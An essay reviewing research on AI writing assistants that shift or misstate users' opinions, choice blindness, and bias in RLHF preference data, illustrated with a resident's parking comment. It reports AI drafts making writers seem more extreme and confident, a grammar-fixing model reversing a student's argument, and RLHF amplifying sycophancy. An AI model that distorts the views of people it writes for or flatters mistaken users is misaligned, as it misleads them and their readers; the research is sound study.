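Changes of mind after conversations with AI can last longer, as in Thomas Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy beliefs. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a University of Waterloo study, people discussed free trade and legal markets for kidneys with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, and the researchers followed them for up to 18 weeks. Most of the changes remained after a week. But these participants considered arguments directly, which may leave a stronger impression than a suggestion read while trying to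 finish a sentence.

Even a brief change of opinion could matter in a public consultation. If the resident opposes permits only on the evening she writes her comment, the traffic board will record a view that she may no longer hold when the board votes.

### When the person now agrees with the draft

Suppose a campaign group gives the resident an assistant that keeps suggesting that permit schemes are a way for towns to raise money. By the time she finishes her comment, she believes this and opposes permits as well as the ban. She reads the comment carefully before sending it and agrees with all of it, so it passes the endorsement test, and asking her to read it again would not help.

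The authorship test may not help either. A writer who accepts none of the AI's suggestions and types every sentence herself passes the test, because she composed both the content and the wording. But in the 2026 study, the opinions of people who accepted no suggestions also shifted.

The only thing left to criticise is how she came to hold her view, the subject of historical accounts of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence rules out deception, so it gives a reason to discount her approval if the group presented the assistant as neutral. But the researchers told some participants about the bias in advance, so they weren't deceived about it, and their opinions shifted just as much. To disqualify their new views, Dworkin would need to show that the suggestions undermined their critical faculties in some other way.

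John Christman's later test is whether people feel alienated from an attitude once they reflect on its history. Researchers came close to applying it when they told participants about the bias afterwards, and the shift in opinions remained. Christman might count the new opinions as the participants' own, but he might also doubt that a short notice made anyone reflect properly. The experiments can't settle which is right, because keeping an opinion in a survey doesn't show how someone feels about its origin.

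Hewitt and colleagues propose a way to judge AI's influence on opinions without deciding which opinions are correct. They compare it with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue in small groups before giving their opinions again. On 65 policy proposals, chatting with AI tended to move opinions in the same directions as earlier deliberative polls had, which is mildly reassuring about ordinary chatbots. But unlike the polls, the chats did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The researchers also warn that two processes can move opinions in the same direction for very different reasons.

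An assistant that steers everyone away from permits would probably do badly on this comparison, since a group of residents with balanced information would at least discuss them. But the comparison measures average changes across many people. To judge one comment, the traffic board would need to know what the resident thought before she opened the assistant, and she may no longer remember that correctly.

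## Do people correct AI drafts that misrepresent them?

An AI draft can misrepresent someone without changing their opinion. The night-shift resident could fix that by editing the draft before she sends it. In the largest study of the problem so far, people edited fewer than a quarter of their AI drafts, and most of their edits were small.

### How approved drafts look to readers

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes five preregistered studies in the UK. In the main study, 1,501 writers each gave their opinions on three political proposals, such as compulsory Covid vaccination. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers gave either the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph to Claude,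 DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which wrote a paragraph on the writer's behalf.

The researchers then asked the writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed 23% of the paragraphs, and a typical edit left the text almost identical (0.96 on a scale where 1 means no change). When asked which version they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, they picked the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraphs, so they weren't choosing the AI version just to save work.

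About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs, without knowing that AI had written any of them, and gave their impressions of the writers. The researchers left out cases where the writer liked the AI version less, since people would be unlikely to send those. The same writers came across quite differently in the two versions:

| Readers' impression | Change with AI, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
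| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also judged the AI-assisted writers to be richer and better educated. The odds that a reader placed a writer in a higher education bracket were about five times as high with AI, and the odds that a reader took the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high.

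Giving the AI bullet points instead of only a rating barely reduced how much it changed readers' impressions of the writer, and giving it the writer's whole paragraph reduced the change by only about half. Across the 20 characteristics that readers rated on a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the AI had only the writer's rating and 10.2 when it had the bullet points. When it had the whole paragraph, the average change was 6.0 with an instruction to improve the paragraph and 4.8 with an instruction to rewrite it. So although the resident's bullet-point comment comes closer to passing the authorship test than a one-click letter, it might give the traffic board an impression of her about as far from the one her own writing would give as if she had typed a single number.

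The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But the three companies' models changed readers' impressions by almost the same amount, which suggests a shared cause. Röttger and colleagues think it is training on human ratings, because raters may prefer answers that seem confident, upbeat and well informed.

### Which changes did writers object to?

The writers also rated how acceptable they would find each kind of change, from 0 to 100. They were happy for AI to make their writing clearer (81 on average) or more informative (73). They didn't want it to make their political views seem more extreme (35). They also generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their opinions, emotions or background, but they approved paragraphs that did all of these things.

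The writers may not have noticed the changes, which would explain this apparent contradiction. They answered a question about AI in general and never learned how readers had rated their own paragraphs. The 4.5-point shift is also an average over thousands of texts, and a writer looking at one paragraph can compare it only with their own sense of how it sounds.

*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) describes several ways people miss a choice that an AI has made for them, all of which could happen with a parking comment. If the draft leaves out permits, the resident has no sentence to object to. If it turns "I'm against the ban" into "I firmly oppose the ban", she will probably be checking the facts and read past the change. If it opens with the cost to working families, she may assume that is how such letters begin and not realise that the AI chose that argument over others.

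### Did the AI misstate people's views or express them better?

A distortion is a difference between what the AI draft conveys and what the person's own writing conveys. It isn't necessarily a mistake, because people can express their own views badly. The resident might type "not very happy about this" at the end of a shift when she is furious. If readers of the AI version think she is strongly opposed, they understand her view more accurately than readers of her own version do.

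Many writers thought something like this had happened. Of those who preferred the AI paragraph, 52% said it reflected their opinion better than their own writing did. These were about a third of all cases in the study.

To find out who is right, researchers need a measure of the person's view that comes from neither text. Suppose readers of the resident's own comment guess that her support for the ban is 25 out of 100, and readers of the AI version guess 12. The same 13-point gap would mean that the AI expressed her view better if she had rated her own support at 10, but that it misrepresented her if she had rated it at 25.

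Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident they were, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. They mention this only briefly in their methods, but it is the best evidence in the paper that the drafts misrepresented people rather than just expressing their views more skilfully.

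The evidence isn't conclusive. Some of the mismatch between writers and readers could come from how they use the scale, since one person's 80 may not mean the same as another's. Accuracy could also fall on average while rising for many individuals, perhaps including some of the third who said the AI had put their view better. And a rating doesn't show whether a reason or condition is missing. The resident and her readers could all put her support for the ban at 10 out of 100 without the readers knowing that she'd accept permits.

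Background characteristics such as education are easier to judge because they are matters of fact. If AI makes nearly everyone sound like a graduate, readers will mistake non-graduates for graduates.

AI changed some writers' apparent confidence much more than others', which is harder to interpret. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unusually hesitant gained about 18 points, while those who already seemed very confident gained fewer than 3. The AI may have helped people who write timidly about views they hold firmly, or it may have hidden real doubt. Part of the gap is probably regression to the mean. Only ten or so readers rated each paragraph, so a very low score was often due to chance, and a second paragraph would tend to score higher whether the writer or the AI wrote it.

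A more direct test would show writers what readers concluded from each version and ask them which conclusion was correct. None of the five studies did this.

### Warnings and instructions made little difference

In a second study, 669 new writers did the same tasks, but most first had to acknowledge a warning about AI. The warnings mentioned changes that people dislike (such as making their opinions seem more extreme), changes they welcome (such as greater clarity), or both. None of the warnings reliably affected how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it to their own.

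Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain why people approve these drafts. That conclusion is fair but limited, because the warnings, like those about biased autocomplete, didn't show writers which sentences to distrust.

In the third study, researchers tried to fix the AI instead. The study had 769 writers and used only bullet points, so the baseline effect was higher, with AI making writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. The researchers first added an instruction that described the problem and told the model to preserve the writer's position. The effect fell to 6.2 points, but the drop was not statistically significant.

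They then tried reranking, in which the AI writes several versions and a program selects one:

1. The AI wrote ten versions of the paragraph from the writer's bullet points.
2. A model trained on readers' ratings from the main study predicted what position readers would see in each version.
3. A second model used the bullet points to predict what position readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph.
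4. The program picked the version that came closest to that prediction in how extreme it seemed, with a heavier penalty for being too extreme than for being too moderate.

(The researchers call both of these reward models, although they predict how readers will see a writer, not which text people will prefer.)

Reranking cut the effect by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. But it also reduced how often writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own, from 58.9% to 48.8%. The paragraphs that seemed less extreme also seemed less clear, confident and knowledgeable, qualities that writers like. Readers' impressions of all these qualities are correlated, so it's hard to reduce one without reducing the others. An AI company that wants people to choose its writing assistant therefore has little commercial reason to adopt reranking.

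Another possible reason for the drop is that reranking is designed to match the writer's own paragraph, not their opinion. If someone writes more timidly than they feel, a perfect reranker would reproduce the timidity, and they might reasonably prefer the version it rejected. The program could also be quite inaccurate for any one person. In tests, the model that worked from bullet points was off by 9.3 points on average, more than the 7.4-point effect it was supposed to reduce.

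#### Readers trusted and believed the AI versions more

The last two studies measured how the changed impressions affect readers. In one, 802 people each had 20p per round and decided how much to give a paragraph's author, on the understanding that the author would receive three times that amount and could send some back. They gave about 1.6p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In the other, 7,996 people rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading about them, and the AI-assisted paragraphs shifted their ratings 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale.

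The gains in trust and persuasion were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions the most. Where it had changed them little, the AI paragraphs were no more persuasive than the human ones. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that distortion itself causes the gains. But they measured distortion across all 20 characteristics, including clarity and informativeness, and AI changed weak writing the most. Many of the "high distortion" cases presumably paired a poor human paragraph with a much better AI one. Readers may have responded to the quality of the argument, as they would have even if the AI had represented the writer's position perfectly.

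### A grammar check can change the argument

The finding that AI makes people appear more extreme seems to conflict with the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which people who relied heavily on a chatbot wrote more neutral essays. But Röttger's models were given a writer's position or reasons to write up, while Abdulhai's participants were answering an open question about money and happiness and could let the chatbot decide what to say. A model may well argue firmly for a position it is given but stay neutral when it isn't given one, though no experiment has tested this explanation.

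Abdulhai and colleagues also tested how AI models revise essays that people have already written. They gave three models 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, along with comments from human experts, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students made fairly small changes that took their essays in various directions, while the models made larger changes that moved all the essays in a similar direction, even when asked to correct only the grammar.

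One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. A model that was supposed to fix the grammar reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It also deleted "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

Nobody asked the students to approve these revisions. If someone had, they might have caught the reversed comparison, since careful proofreading should find that kind of error. A missing "perhaps" is much easier to overlook, and small changes like that could make a writer seem more confident than they are.

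### Choice blindness

People sometimes miss much bigger changes to what they have said. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the experiment that gave choice blindness its name. The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some of the choices, he handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times with each person, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead, and people sometimes didn't notice.

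People noticed 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers included suspicions mentioned afterwards. The rest of the time, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people praised features that only the rejected face had.

#### Moral and political opinions

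Strangers' faces matter little to most people, so the group moved on to opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a park rated how much they agreed with 12 moral statements. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden from mass surveillance of email now found their mark next to a statement that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked them to read the reversed statement aloud, confirm that they agreed with it, and explain why.

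People corrected 47% of the reversals, usually saying that they must have misread the question. But 69% of people accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unmistakably for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions caught more, but still missed almost a third of the reversals when their original answer was at the very end of the scale.

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment conducted during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. 113 people completed a survey on 12 campaign issues, and the experimenter secretly replaced their answers with a set that favoured the other side. The participants corrected 22% of the altered answers that they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the results with them, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the wrong political camp.

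When participants were asked again how they would vote, 10% switched from one coalition to the other and another 19% became undecided, while a comparison group with unaltered answers hardly changed. The headline figure of up to 48% open to switching sides is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes 12% who were undecided both before and after.

#### Later experiments

Other researchers have repeated the basic finding, but the share of changes that people catch varies a great deal:

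| What the researchers altered | How they did it | Share of changes people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of face | card trick | 13% at the time, at most 26% in all |
| Moral opinions | paper slip | 47% |
| Political opinions, Sweden | replaced answer sheet | 22% |
| Political opinions, Argentina | replaced answer sheet | 40% |
| Political opinions, Argentina | website | 45% |
| Political opinions, United States | magic trick | 12% |
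| Political opinions, United States | less magical procedure | 41% |

The Argentine figures come from *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), which copied the Swedish design before the 2015 presidential election. More than 3,000 people completed the online version. It counted anyone who wanted to change an altered answer as having caught the alteration, so the 45% may include people who had simply changed their minds. People were also less confident about altered answers they left alone, perhaps because they had partly noticed that something was wrong.

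The effect on voting did not carry over. None of the 56 Argentines in the face-to-face version switched candidates, and the online group switched no more often than chance would explain. Many in the face-to-face group said their feelings about the other party were too strong to switch, or that the questions hadn't covered what they cared about. So people can accept a false record of their answers without changing how they vote.

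*Depolarizing American voters* suggests why it might matter whether people answer on paper or on a screen. People don't expect their answers on a paper form to change, so if the answers look wrong, they naturally conclude that these are their real opinions or that they made several bad mistakes, whereas on a screen they can blame the software.

#### Did people notice and say nothing?

The most serious criticism of this research is that people who don't mention a swap may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people in total. After each choice, the screen sometimes showed the picture the person had rejected, and they had five seconds to look at it before explaining why they'd picked it. People reported 56% of the swaps with colour photographs and 60% of those with faces.

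The researchers then revealed the trick and asked participants to identify the swapped pairs. Participants identified 65.5% of the swaps they had not mentioned earlier. Many had thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the false pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils had also widened, a sign of surprise, when a false picture appeared, whether or not they mentioned it.

People later identified 83% of the unreported swaps with colour photographs but only 29% with faces, the material used in the original experiment. Some of those who failed may have noticed at the time and forgotten, but others probably never noticed. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use sleight of hand, although they expect that some people in those experiments also notice swaps without reporting them.

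Hall and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2012. They told people that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions, and at the end they gave them several chances to say that something had seemed odd. Most people who had missed a reversal seemed astonished when they learned about it. Most likely, some people miss the change and others notice it but say nothing, in proportions that depend on the material and on how awkward it is to complain.

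#### What this means for AI drafts

Someone reviewing an AI draft has an advantage over these participants because she knows a model wrote it and has no reason to assume it matches her opinion. But the errors she is looking for are usually much smaller than a reversed answer. If people let about half of the reversals of their own moral opinions pass, it isn't surprising that they let a slightly overstated paragraph pass.

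The resemblance to the altered survey may grow with time. Suppose the traffic board calls the resident to a hearing three months later and reads her comment back to her. She may have forgotten which sentences were hers, and the comment has her name on it, so she might defend a sentence she never really agreed with. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with AI drafts, but *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a version in which researchers swapped the choices of people comparing pairs of texts, a task much like that of annotators who produce preference data.

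The resident's approval misleads the board whether she missed the wrong sentence or noticed it and couldn't be bothered to complain, but the difference matters to anyone designing the form. People who notice mistakes and stay silent need an easy way to fix them and some sign that corrections are welcome, but an edit button won't help people who don't notice the mistakes.

### Do people feel that AI-drafted text is theirs?

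A person could easily agree with a text without feeling that it is their own. Röttger's writers often said that the AI had captured their opinion, while the heavy chatbot users in Abdulhai's experiment were more likely than others to say that their essay was not in their voice.

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) chose a personal kind of writing to study this feeling. They had 30 people each produce four postcards to a friend from an imaginary trip to New York and post them on a website. Each person wrote one postcard alone, edited up to 30 words of one written by GPT-3, chose one from three GPT-3 versions, and received one as GPT-3 wrote it. They then rated who each text should belong to, on a scale from "me" to "AI".

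People felt that the postcard they had written was theirs and that the other three belonged more to the AI. They felt more in control when they could edit a postcard than when they could only choose or receive one, and those who felt more in control also tended to feel more ownership. But people didn't feel significantly more ownership of a postcard they had edited than of one they had received. With 30 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it doesn't support the idea that a few light edits make a text feel like one's own.

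The website had a box for the author's name. For each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned the AI in that box, and most put just their own name. This is the ghostwriter effect mentioned earlier. Postcards from a model trained on a person's own writing sounded more like that person, but the person did not feel any more ownership of them.

Of the 30 participants, 17 thought that labelling AI-assisted text should not be compulsory. One reasoned that it should be fine as long as the person reviews the text before sending it, which is more or less the endorsement test. Others thought that a friend would be offended to learn that they hadn't bothered to write the postcard themselves. One of the 13 who wanted compulsory labels said that leaving them out felt a bit like cheating.

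People might be more careful about authorship in a comment to a public body, which has consequences, than in a postcard from an imaginary trip. They might also have more to hide. In *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, Fang and Lee (2025) review the research and list likely influences on whether people admit to using AI, including the chance of being found out, the penalty for lying and how they expect readers to react. They report that writers are far less likely to credit an AI than a human collaborator.

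People don't always credit human ghostwriters either. In Draxler and colleagues' second experiment, with 96 people, some of the postcards supposedly came from a human ghostwriter. The gap between who people thought owned the text and whom they named as its author was larger for the human ghostwriter than for the AI. So part of the ghostwriter effect isn't specific to AI. People are used to putting their names to words they don't entirely regard as theirs, such as the printed verse in a greetings card.

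## What does approval without authorship do to preference data?

AI drafts tend to err in the same direction, so combining thousands of them can give a misleading result. Preference data can have the same problem when annotators approve choices a model suggested, and training another model on those choices can make the error larger.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Suppose 1,000 residents comment on the parking ban, and the traffic board scores each comment from 0 to 100 for how extreme it seems. The scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error, which measures how far the average is likely to be off by chance, is 25 / √1,000, or about 0.8 points.

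Now suppose a chatbot drafted all the comments and made each resident seem 4.5 points more extreme, the average shift that Röttger and colleagues found in their main study. The standard error is still about 0.8, but the average is 4.5 points too high. With 100,000 comments, the standard error would fall to 0.08, but the bias would still be 4.5. Counting both kinds of error, the average from a thousand AI drafts is about as accurate as one from 30 residents writing for themselves.

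If the true average were 60, the board would typically report 64.5, give or take 1.5, so the usual margin of error would not show that the figure was too high. The drafts could also make the result look more precise, because AI makes people seem more alike. In the same study, readers' ratings of how confident writers were had a standard deviation of 24.1 points for human paragraphs and 20.5 for AI ones.

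This is only an illustration, and the harm depends on what the board wants to know. Making everyone seem more extreme makes supporters and opponents look further apart. If the town is evenly split, average support for the ban would hardly change, but the town would look more divided than it is. If four fifths of residents oppose the ban, the average would move about 2.7 points towards opposition.

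### A suggestion can reverse a majority

Preference data consist of choices, so a shared bias affects them a little differently. In short form, the Bradley–Terry formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A bias that raised both scores equally would cancel out, but a suggestion favours one answer. If δ is the effect of suggesting A, the probability becomes σ(r_A − r_B + δ).

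Suppose annotators slightly prefer B, with a true difference of −0.2, and that δ is 0.5:

| What the annotators see | Input to σ | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | −0.2 | 45% |
| A always suggested | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 | 57% |
| B always suggested | −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 | 33% |
| A or B suggested at random | 0.3 or −0.7 | 45% |

When the software always suggests A, the majority preference switches from B to A. A reward model trained on these choices would learn that A is better by 0.3, although annotators choosing without a suggestion would have favored B by 0.2. Collecting more comparisons would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

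These numbers are also invented, but an effect of 0.5 isn't unreasonably large. It would turn an even split into 62% to 38%. Annotators in the suggested-label experiment seem to have shifted more than that, although they were selecting labels rather than comparing two answers.

Suggesting A or B at random almost removes the problem. The share choosing A is then 45.3% instead of 45.0%, and the majority can't flip however large δ is. A very strong effect would still make the preference for B look weaker than it is. If δ were 2, 48% would choose A. A developer who records which answer the software suggested can also correct for this by averaging the two inputs in the table: (0.3 − 0.7) / 2 = −0.2.

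Randomising works only if suggestions for A and B are equally persuasive. Suppose A sounds more confident, so that suggesting it has an effect of 0.5 and suggesting B only 0.1. The inputs are then 0.3 and −0.3, and the data show a tie. Randomising also defeats the usual purpose of a suggestion, which is to point annotators to the answer the model rates higher. But if the model always suggests that answer, nobody can tell from the choices how much of the result is the annotators' preference and how much is δ.

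### Training can enlarge a small bias

Once a bias is in the reward model, the next step of RLHF can amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time. Annotators lean slightly towards agreement, so agreeing earns 0.5 points more than correcting the user, and the answers are otherwise equal. With β at 1, the trained model agrees 41% of the time. With β at 4, it agrees 76% of the time, although the annotators' bias is the same. A more factually reliable model that agreed only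 1% of the time before training would reach 7% with β at 4.

Not every lean towards agreement has this effect. Under weak training pressure, the effect depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one, so a few pairings where agreement almost always loses can outweigh many where it wins slightly more often than not. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and training would make the model less sycophantic.

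Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. On those questions, generating more answers and keeping the one with the highest score made sycophancy more common. On the others, which were the majority, it made sycophancy rarer.

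The lean towards agreement seems to come at least partly from people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of human preference data, which found that annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because the judge then holds the same misconceptions as the prompt's writer. If so, approvals from ordinary users, like the resident who accepts a draft of her own comment, would be riskier training data than judgements from strangers.

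They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy: a penalty for agreeing with a false belief, which would be 0.5 points in the example above. To apply it, developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be subtle, such as when a model leaves out the facts on the other side.

### Do annotators remember what they chose?

A suggestion should most influence people with a weak hold on their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu measured that hold by applying the choice-blindness trick to preference data. Fifty people on Prolific each picked the better AI answer in 20 pairs. After some choices, Wu showed them a single answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. Four times per person, it was the answer they had rejected.

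People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which connected the name with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer in its place, which described Lucifer itself as a planet. The participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

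But most of the reasons people gave weren't like that:

| What the reason referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself ("This is not the answer I selected") | 9% |
| Something in the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Something in the answer they had rejected | 21% |
| Nothing specific ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

More than a third of the time, then, people described the answer they had preferred while looking at the other one. They had evidently taken in something about their choice, even if they didn't notice the swap. Others may have noticed and kept quiet, since nine people who hadn't objected to any of their swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

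The 91% figure doesn't measure how many preference labels are wrong. Annotation platforms store the answer that someone clicked and don't swap it afterwards. A missed swap shows that a person had a weak grasp of what they chose, not that they chose badly. An annotator can compare two answers carefully, pick the better one, and a few seconds later not remember which sentences it contained. The experiment also hid the rejected answer, whereas professional platforms often keep both on the screen, as Wu acknowledges.

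The experiment is more informative about approval used as a check. If a model had recorded these participants' choices wrongly and then asked them to confirm the record, most would apparently have done so. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That comparison involved no trick, and its result is more worrying for preference data itself.

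Using AI judges instead of people doesn't clearly solve the problem. Wu also calmly told 15 language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some of those nine relied on being able to reread their earlier reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52% when its first reply contained only the choice. When the experimenter said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Stronger models have since replaced most of the ones tested.

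### Wrong labels are hard to see

In the last part of the study, Wu tested what would happen if many labels really were wrong. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 human comparisons after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of them. For the smaller of two kinds of reward model, accuracy on untouched test comparisons fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped, 2.5 points at 20%, and 4.5 points at 30%. Accuracy dropped to chance, a fall of 17.4 points, only at 50%, where the labels were pure noise. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss that a tenth or even a fifth of the labels were wrong.

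The formula for random errors explains why. If 70% of people prefer A and a random 30% of labels are swapped, A still wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the recorded comparisons. The recorded preference is smaller, but most labels still favor A, and accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score. For the smaller reward model, the average gap between the scores of winning and losing answers halved when 16% of labels were wrong, compared with 33% for the larger one.

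The stable accuracy is partly good news, because random mistakes mostly leave the ranking unchanged. Mistakes concentrated in close comparisons did much more damage. Swapping the 30% of comparisons with the narrowest gaps almost destroyed what the reward models had learned, while swapping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. A suggestion is also most likely to change the label when the comparison is close. But none of these tests reproduces the effect of a suggestion, which would push labels in one consistent direction across the whole dataset.

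Another test used the damaged reward models to choose answers through best-of-N selection. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. When the undamaged reward model scored these picks, they got worse as the share of wrong labels rose, and at 50% they were no better than answers picked at random. But every damaged reward model gave its own picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

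The result at 50% was inevitable because a reward model trained on random labels can learn only accidental patterns, such as differences in length. It still tended to score longer answers higher. The judge was another reward model from the same study, not a person, and the study did not train a full language model on the damaged scores. The experiment shows that errors in preference data can matter long before the usual test reveals them. It does not show how many such errors real datasets contain, and that figure is needed to connect missed swaps with worse chatbots.

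### Are the answers preferences at all?

One way to look for such errors is to see whether people contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should do this before they decide how to combine anyone's judgements. They divide annotators' responses into four types:

| Type | What the response reflects | Example of one person's ratings out of 100 | What to do with it |
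|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A fault in the task, or confusion about it | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | Fix the task or screen annotators |
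| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | Train on it |

Four kinds of consistency help to tell them apart. Annotators should give similar ratings to the same item on different days, to the same request in different words, and to the same pair of answers in either order. They should also take a coherent position across items that involve the same value. Passing these tests is not quite enough, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent while answering a different question from a colleague who reads it as "kind".

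The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, in which one person's ratings of identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and only 1 as a genuine preference. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common each type is among ratings in general. The classification also relied on the researchers' own judgement of which content could give someone a genuine preference.

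Ghafouri and colleagues tested wording on a second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. They picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

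The zero is hard to defend. But the first prompt also averaged 15 points higher, so perhaps many people saw a real difference between the two. About 71% of the ratings on equivalent pairs were within 15 points of each other.

#### What the 18.6% figure counts

The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. According to the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels of the more consistent half of raters disagreed with panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, while panels of the less consistent half disagreed with them on 11.

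Seventeen out of 150 is 11.3%. Only the two counts together, 28 prompts, come close to 18.6%, so the headline figure seems to be the sum of two separate effects, one from dropping the inconsistent raters and one from dropping the consistent ones. Unless the researchers left many prompts out of the total, the figure for the filter they recommend is about 11%. Some of those flips would probably have happened with any smaller group of raters, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts. Dropping half the raters at random would be a useful comparison.

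This analysis also has a problem in how it measures inconsistency. For each theme, such as self-harm, it measures how much a person's ratings vary across all the prompts on that theme, relative to random sets of prompts that the same person rated. It doesn't compare two ratings of the same prompt. But the prompts in *PluriHarms* range from harmless to dangerous by design. Someone who gives 15 to a question about recognising the signs of self-harm and 90 to a request for methods would look less consistent than someone who gives 80 to both, although the first person may have read more carefully.

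This could help explain another finding. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm, which the researchers take as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. Perhaps it does, but people who react strongly to certain topics would also give those topics consistently high ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering on this measure would produce a better reward model.

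### Weak preferences still carry information

Many economists and statisticians would reply that people's choices can be useful even if their opinions aren't settled. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that choices vary. If someone picks A three times out of four, depending on their mood and what they notice, they have a mild preference for A, which the model represents as a score difference of about 1.1. Someone who decides on the spot still reveals which considerations matter to them.

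Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences. But they object that the same formula also treats a person's response as a mild preference when the person has no view at all, or when their choice depends on something irrelevant, such as which answer came first.

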